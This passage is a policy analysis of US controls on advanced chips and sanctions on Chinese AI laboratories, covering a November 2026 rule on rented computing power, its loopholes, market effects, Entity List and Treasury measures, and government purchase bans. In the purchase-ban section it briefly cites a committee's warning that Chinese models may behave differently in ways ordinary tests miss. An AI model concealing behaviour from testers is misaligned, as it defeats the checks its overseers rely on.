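Sellers also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

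The rule also addresses chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. Factories already had to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The rule leaves designers from China and some other countries with fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

The table applies the rule to some invented cases.

| Case | Licence needed under the November rule? |
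|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports B300s for local customers | Yes, because Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| An American company imports B300s to Malaysia for American customers | No, but the seller must report the sale |
| A Finnish data centre imports 2,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese AI laboratory | Yes |
| The same data centre imports 500 H100s for the laboratory, which rents nothing else there | No, because this is below the limit |
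| A Chinese online shop rents 2,000 H100s in Finland only to recommend products | No, because commercial recommendation systems are exempt |
| A Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s that are already in Virginia | Probably not |

### Likely gaps in the rule

The largest gap in the controls may be that American data centres can rent chips to Chinese customers. A sale to a company operating inside the United States is not an export, even if that company has a foreign parent (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), so BIS has few means of stopping these rentals. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS more power to stop them, but the Senate had not passed it by December.

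Carnegie also suggests why officials might have left remote access open on purpose. While Chinese companies rent from American providers, the US government can learn something about their work and threaten to cut them off later. If they move to Huawei's cloud, the government loses both advantages.

The second weakness is the knowledge requirement. A Chinese laboratory can rent through a Singaporean company with a local director and a plausible business plan. The rule obliges data centres and chip sellers to check who owns and controls their customers, directly or indirectly, which should expose simpler front companies. Checking is harder for a provider that rents to resellers, because it may never deal with the final user.

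A customer could also stay below the limit at each of several unconnected data centres. This would not help much with training, since linking the sites to train one model would probably make them count as one data centre, but it would work well for running finished models. The equivalent of 760 H100s is enough to run about 30 copies of Kimi K3, and a company could rent that much in each of two cities.

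The exemption for recommendation systems is another loophole, because the same chips can rank videos and train language models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, needs chips for both. An inspector would have to examine what the chips were doing, because knowing who had rented them would reveal very little.

Finally, the rule constrains the use of chips already abroad less. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's statements about the legal position of existing data centres are contestable. An operator with all the chips it wants may risk breaking the rule, whereas one that needs more Nvidia chips next year has good reason to obey it.

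### The first weeks under the rule

The price of renting a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing power. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, said data centres in Asia were trying to sell US buyers capacity meant for Chinese customers.

The price fall would fit with the rule pushing Chinese customers out of the market, but it is small, and the price was still 58 per cent higher than a year earlier. Jain did not name any sellers or buyers. Stan also reports that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, which suggests chips remain scarce worldwide.

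Governments and suppliers reacted quickly. Malaysia told 117 approved data centre projects to comply. An unnamed industry insider said Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other partners that it was suspending server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand for the time being. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported this on 1 December and added that lenders had delayed loans to a company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients.

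The most direct evidence about Chinese models concerns Moonshot, which usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited by The Business Times on 26 November. Z.AI also fears that the rule will further delay its GLM-5.5.

Moonshot's figure is a worst-case forecast, because the rule allows licences and the company may find other chips. The figure is still informative, because a company that wants investors and customers has little reason to exaggerate its problems, though it might do so to persuade Beijing to secure it more chips.

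If Moonshot took twice as long between releases, the average lag for a state that relies on its published weights would grow but less than double. Suppose each new model comes out two months behind the best closed one and remains Moonshot's best for six months. The lag then grows from two months to eight before the next release, and averages five. With a year between releases, it would grow from two months to 14 and average eight, an increase of three months in the average. The increase would be smaller if another developer published a good model in the meantime.

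Garcia Herrero suggests watching Malaysia's server imports and the number of licences BIS grants for Chinese tenants. Both should give better evidence in 2027, though the rule may not last that long in its present form. A trade truce between the United States and China ends on 10 January, and Garcia Herrero expects much to depend on the talks before then.

### Whether the controls have slowed China down

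Critics of the chip controls point out that Chinese models have come closer to American ones with the controls in force. By Raschka's count, their lag at release roughly halved between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot said Kimi K3 performed close to Anthropic's Fable.

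Chinese laboratories have far fewer chips than American ones, but they have not fallen as far behind as they would have if computing power decided everything. According to Epoch AI, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. About 10 per cent has gone to China, or roughly a seventh of the American share, including the chips China makes itself. Counting chips rented abroad would narrow the difference somewhat.

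But these results come from a period when the controls had large gaps. If a third of the chips in China were smuggled, and rented chips abroad made up 23 per cent of the total, Chinese companies got roughly half of their computing power through smuggling or renting. The two estimates come from different sources and years, so the combined figure is rough. Chinese companies also bought large numbers of H20s legally. Their progress under these conditions is weak evidence of what would happen if the United States closed most of the routes at once, which it began to do only in November.

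The high price of smuggled chips shows that the controls had some effect, even though some buyers evaded them. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Chinese buyers would not pay that much if they could get what they needed legally or from Huawei. At double the price, a laboratory with a fixed budget gets half as many chips, so it can run fewer experiments and has less capacity to serve users.

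It is harder to say how much the controls delayed the best Chinese models, because Chinese developers also have much less money. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even in an open market. The controls most likely raised costs and limited scale from 2022 to 2026, and delayed the strongest models by some months at most. A longer delay is possible if the new rule holds.

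### Whether scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient

In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, Chan said that Chinese developers concentrate on efficient models partly because they are short of computing power and capital, and partly because of Beijing's priorities.

DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known example. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's engineers rewrote low-level code to work around the slow connections. They would have had much less reason to do this with ordinary H100s, so in this case the controls led to a specific improvement.

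More efficient training methods do not show that the controls helped China overall. Suppose a Chinese laboratory with 10,000 chips finds a method that halves the computation needed to train a model. It can then train as if it had 20,000 chips. If it publishes the method, an American laboratory with 100,000 chips can train as if it had 200,000, and still has ten times as much computing power. American developers also want to save money on computing power, and would probably have found some of the same methods themselves.

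More efficient training does more to weaken controls on a particular ability. If a model that can break into company networks takes 10^26 operations to train this year and half as many next year, laboratories with fewer chips could then train one, whatever happens at the frontier.

### Huawei's chips

Before the export controls, Nvidia had 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The controls forced Nvidia's customers to look elsewhere, and Beijing's limits on imports have pushed them further towards Chinese suppliers. An industry insider told Yicai that Chinese companies will build new data centres with domestic servers in 2027 even if this means moving more slowly and earning less.

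Huawei cannot yet supply nearly enough chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory, which the December 2024 controls are meant to block. Chinese manufacturers are trying to make the memory themselves, and the forecast would be too low if they succeeded. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

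Garcia Herrero reports that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a rival Chinese chip, Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform about 55 to 75 per cent below the H100. A buyer therefore needs two to four of them to match one H100, which dates from 2022. The companies must also compete with makers of phone and car chips for limited production capacity at SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker. Epoch AI found in 2025 that training was also harder because Huawei's chips were spread among many developers and had high defect rates.

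These drawbacks matter less for running a finished model, which can be done on slow chips and does not require thousands of them in one place. Chinese companies could move much of that work to Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. If they do, the November rule will delay their next models less than the loss of rented chips alone would suggest.

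## Blacklisting the companies that make models

The chip controls apply to every company headquartered in China, whatever it has done. The United States can also single out one developer through BIS's Entity List or a Treasury designation. The table shows how each would affect a Chinese laboratory that publishes open-weight models.

| What the laboratory relies on | Entity List entry | Treasury designation |
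|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Suppliers need a licence and can usually expect a refusal | Americans may not sell it anything without Treasury permission |
| Rented computing power | Not clearly covered | American cloud companies must close its account |
| Investors | No restriction | Americans may not buy its shares or freely sell those they own |
| Payments | Still legal | US banks block them, including dollar payments between foreigners that pass through New York |
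| Foreign customers | May keep buying its services | Often still allowed under their own law, but their banks may refuse to pay |
| Websites that host its weights | May keep hosting them | American sites would probably have to close its account |
| Copies already downloaded | No effect | No effect |

### What an Entity List entry adds

An Entity List entry also removes most licence exceptions, according to a notice in the Federal Register. But it changes little for the most advanced chips, because sellers already need a licence to supply them to any Chinese company. It matters more for Nvidia's H200, because BIS now considers sales of that chip to China case by case and would probably refuse a listed laboratory where it might approve an unlisted one. An entry usually extends the licence requirement to ordinary equipment and software too, which Chinese companies can normally buy from the United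 States without a licence.

A listing makes even less difference to a company's access to chips rented abroad, because the November 2026 rule from BIS restricts overseas data centres that serve companies headquartered in China, whether or not those companies are listed.

Axios reported in July that the administration had considered listing Chinese laboratories. The list covers only what others send to a company, so an American business could still download a listed laboratory's weights and run them on its own machines. Axios therefore overstated the effect when it wrote that listing would effectively cut off American access to the laboratories' models without a licence. An American business would have to be more careful with a listed laboratory's hosted service, because a programmer who pasted their employer's unpublished source code into a question would be sending technology to a listed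 party, which could require a licence.

### What a Treasury designation adds

A designation would do much more damage to a laboratory that sells hosted access to foreigners, because the laboratory could lose its American customers, cloud accounts and ability to accept dollars at once.

Dorsey's *Commerce Extends US Export Control Restrictions* (2025) notes that OFAC's rule on subsidiaries depends on ownership of at least 50 per cent, not on control. If OFAC designated only a laboratory's founder, who held 30 per cent of the shares but most of the votes, the laboratory would not automatically be blocked.

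The Treasury also has a milder list, which only stops Americans from trading a company's shares and related securities. It put SenseTime, a Chinese maker of facial-recognition software, on that list in December 2021, days before the company was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and raised about $740 million before the end of the month. Losing American investors is therefore a weak penalty for a company that can raise enough money elsewhere.

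Neither measure can take back downloaded weights, and a designated laboratory could still publish new ones. Moonshot, for example, could put its next model on ModelScope, a Chinese site that Alibaba runs, so even a complete ban by Hugging Face would not keep Russia from downloading it. A designation could delay adversaries only by leaving the laboratory with less money or computing power for later models.

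### Zhipu since January 2025

On 15 January 2025 BIS announced that it was adding Zhipu, now called Z.AI, and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. BIS said their AI research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

Zhipu had little trouble raising money in China. State-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) in March 2025, and two Shanghai state investors added a billion yuan in July. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, raising HK$4.35 billion ($558 million).

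It is less clear where Zhipu's chips came from. Its prospectus shows that computing services accounted for about 70 per cent of its research spending in the first half of 2025, so it was mostly renting other companies' machines. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image generator it said was trained entirely on Huawei chips, but training its main language models is a much larger job. The same month it limited new subscriptions to its coding service because it was short of computing power.

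After the listing, the company released at least seven versions of its main model between July 2025 and November 2026, from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.4. GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by only a few months. American companies helped distribute the company's models. Amazon added GLM-4.7 to Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, in February 2026, more than a year after the listing.

Zhipu's record shows that a listed developer can still raise money, get computing power and stay within months of the frontier. It does not show how much the listing held Zhipu back, because nobody knows what the company would have achieved without it. Comparing Zhipu before and after the listing would be misleading, because two other things changed that month. On 2 January 2025 a Treasury rule began to bar Americans from many investments in Chinese developers of large models, listed or not. On 20 January DeepSeek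 published R1, which drew investors to Chinese AI and led Zhipu to publish more of its own models.

The nearest comparison is MiniMax, which was not on the Entity List and went public in Hong Kong one day after Zhipu. It raised slightly more, about $620 million, and its shares roughly doubled on the first day, while Zhipu's rose 13 per cent. Zhipu's place on the Entity List may explain some of that difference. But investors had other reasons to value the companies differently, since MiniMax earned most of its revenue from consumer apps used abroad and Zhipu from installing models for Chinese organisations.

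The evidence on computing power is no clearer. Moonshot, which was not listed either, also had to suspend subscriptions in 2026 because it could not meet demand. The November rule on rented chips applies to both companies, so the possible delay to GLM-5.5 is not evidence of the Entity List's effect.

State support also makes the effect of the listing on Zhipu harder to judge. Chinese officials may have given the company money to make up for the listing, which would hide some of the harm, or they may have planned to support it anyway. The House Homeland Security Committee describes state capital as part of a Chinese strategy to spread open-weight models, which suggests that at least some of the money would have come without American pressure.

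A better study would compare several listed developers with unlisted ones that had similar customers, funding and chips before January 2025. The comparison would still be difficult, because BIS chooses companies partly for their military ties, and Beijing may be most eager to help those same companies.

### The decision to hold off listing DeepSeek

On 16 June 2026, Reuters reported in *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department had not published the decision. More than 100 other companies had also yet to be listed. The committee had approved listing at least 75 Chinese organisations that worked on advanced chips, chip-making equipment or AI models.

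Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly explain the delay, and said it used the list and its other tools every day. But it had added nobody to the list since October 2025, a gap that Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the longest in more than a decade.

Distillation was only part of the case for listing DeepSeek. A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that the company supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips. The government has not published proof.

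The delay may have mattered less for DeepSeek than for obscure companies. American suppliers already know DeepSeek and can be careful, but they may not recognise a small firm that sells drone parts to Russia. A person involved told Reuters that this made listing such firms more important.

China's Foreign Ministry responded the next day by urging Washington to stop weaponising trade and technology. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) also quoted an expert who called the reported delay a positive signal for relations. By approving a listing but not publishing it, Washington gains something to bargain with, but also shows other laboratories that it may not carry out its threats.

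### The threat against Moonshot

Five weeks later, the administration threatened sanctions over distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on Fox Business on 21 July that if overseas models were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft", according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The immediate target was Moonshot, which denies copying Fable's answers. Those answers could have helped only in the last stage of Kimi K3's training.

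Bessent probably has the legal power. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of January 2023 provides for sanctions on foreigners who knowingly engage in significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must also pose, or be likely to pose, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or economic health. The government would still have to decide that the copied answers were trade secrets.

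Just Security published a suggestion that American developers instead take such complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of goods that infringe intellectual property. This would probably not work for downloaded weights, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015) that the commission's authority covers physical goods and not files sent over the internet.

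No public listing or designation of Moonshot or DeepSeek appears to have followed by early December 2026. BIS did blacklist an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, on 23 November, but over chips rather than Alibaba's Qwen models. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, the cloud company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, had pledged computer equipment to Apex as security under a financial arrangement. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

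BIS listed Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies because of a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The listing does not cover Alibaba itself. Even BIS's suspended rule on affiliates would cover only companies that a listed party owns, not the listed party's parent.

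Bessent's threat shows little sign of having deterred anyone at first. The distillation campaign that OpenAI attributes partly to Moonshot peaked on 24 and 25 July, three days after the interview. If the attribution is right, people at the company either had not changed their plans or did not believe the threat. The threat could still deter laboratories over a longer period, particularly one that plans to sell shares to foreigners, but outsiders cannot easily observe a campaign that a laboratory decided not to start.

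### Bans on government purchase and use

The US government can also refuse to use a company's products. The Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list) is now the broadest measure of this kind. An update on 8 June 2026 brought the list to 188 companies, and a ban on defence contracts with them took effect on 30 June, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026). The department added Alibaba in June. Alibaba sued, and in October a federal judge in California blocked some of the lobbying restrictions that come with the listing, according to a Bloomberg report cited by ifeng.

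Congress has dealt with models more directly. The defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to keep AI from DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, off its systems. The No Adversarial AI Act would apply a similar ban to every federal agency. John Moolenaar introduced it in the House on 25 June 2025, and Congress.wiki's *No Adversarial AI Act* recorded no further progress as of May 2026. Krishnamoorthi's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* proposed a similar scheme in 2025. It would give a federal council 60 days to list AI developed by foreign adversaries and require the government to publish the list within 180 days.

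Later proposals include H.R. 10670 in the House and section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill, which has a clause on derivative models. Neither binds an agency unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends.

The derivative clause addresses a weakness in bans that name a developer. An American contractor can retrain Qwen, rename it and sell it to an agency that does not know its origin. The House Homeland Security Committee found in November that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

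But deciding what counts as a derivative is difficult. DeepSeek's Llama-based model is an American model that a Chinese company trained further. A broad definition could also cover an American model trained on a few thousand answers generated by Qwen, while a narrow one could miss a Chinese model that somebody had altered and merged with others. Either way, officials would have to rely largely on what sellers told them, because a model's weights carry no reliable record of their origin.

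Such bans have reasonable grounds. The committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. It compares them to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that small American carriers kept buying after a warning from Congress in 2012. The government later paid billions of dollars to remove that equipment. Replacing a model is usually easier than replacing radio masts, but it becomes harder once an agency has built many programs around it.

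These measures protect American systems from foreign models. They do not deny an adversary anything, because the Chinese army can run Qwen whether or not the Pentagon does. The developer may lose some sales, but not from agencies that were downloading its weights for free. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that Congress advanced in September 2026 to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. That bill would not deny an adversary anything either, and at most it would slowly weaken Chinese developers by drawing customers away.

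### Retaliation

A measure can provoke China even if it denies the country nothing. On 22 June 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon expanded the 1260H list, China barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called this a response to the expansion. The ten include drone makers and two producers of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets.

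China could retaliate more strongly by reinstating its 2024 ban on most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, where manufacturers use them in chips, night-vision equipment and ammunition. China suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The United States suspended its own rule on the affiliates of listed companies as part of the same trade truce, as Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. If Washington designated DeepSeek or Moonshot in early 2027, Beijing could therefore respond quickly and at considerable cost to American manufacturers.

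Beijing does not respond to every listing this way. It announced the latest extension on 24 November, one day after BIS listed Apex and Megaspeed and five days after the new rule on rented chips. Officials may have settled the extension earlier, so the timing is only weak evidence that China will tolerate such measures.

### Contact on AI safety

Blacklisting can also make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on preventing accidents and misuse. In May 2024 Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. BIS listed it eight months later. Zhipu's staff have continued to work on safety in public, including on a framework for open-weight models written with Concordia AI. The Entity List does not restrict published research.

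The risk is that cautious organisations go further than the law requires. After BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, the IEEE, a US-based association of engineers, stopped Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

A Treasury designation would restrict contact more severely. An American laboratory could probably still read a designated developer's papers, but it might need a Treasury licence to test the developer's unreleased model or help repair its safeguards. Losing this cooperation would be serious if the developer kept publishing weights that anyone could download. China could also suspend talks with the American government, as it did with nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

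Listing a well-known laboratory adds little restriction relative to the diplomatic harm, unless the laboratory depends heavily on American goods that it can still buy. A Treasury designation could hurt it much more, but would carry a greater risk of retaliation. Companies that secretly buy chips for such laboratories are better targets, because a listing warns suppliers who might not know the real customer and can stop chips that have not yet been delivered.
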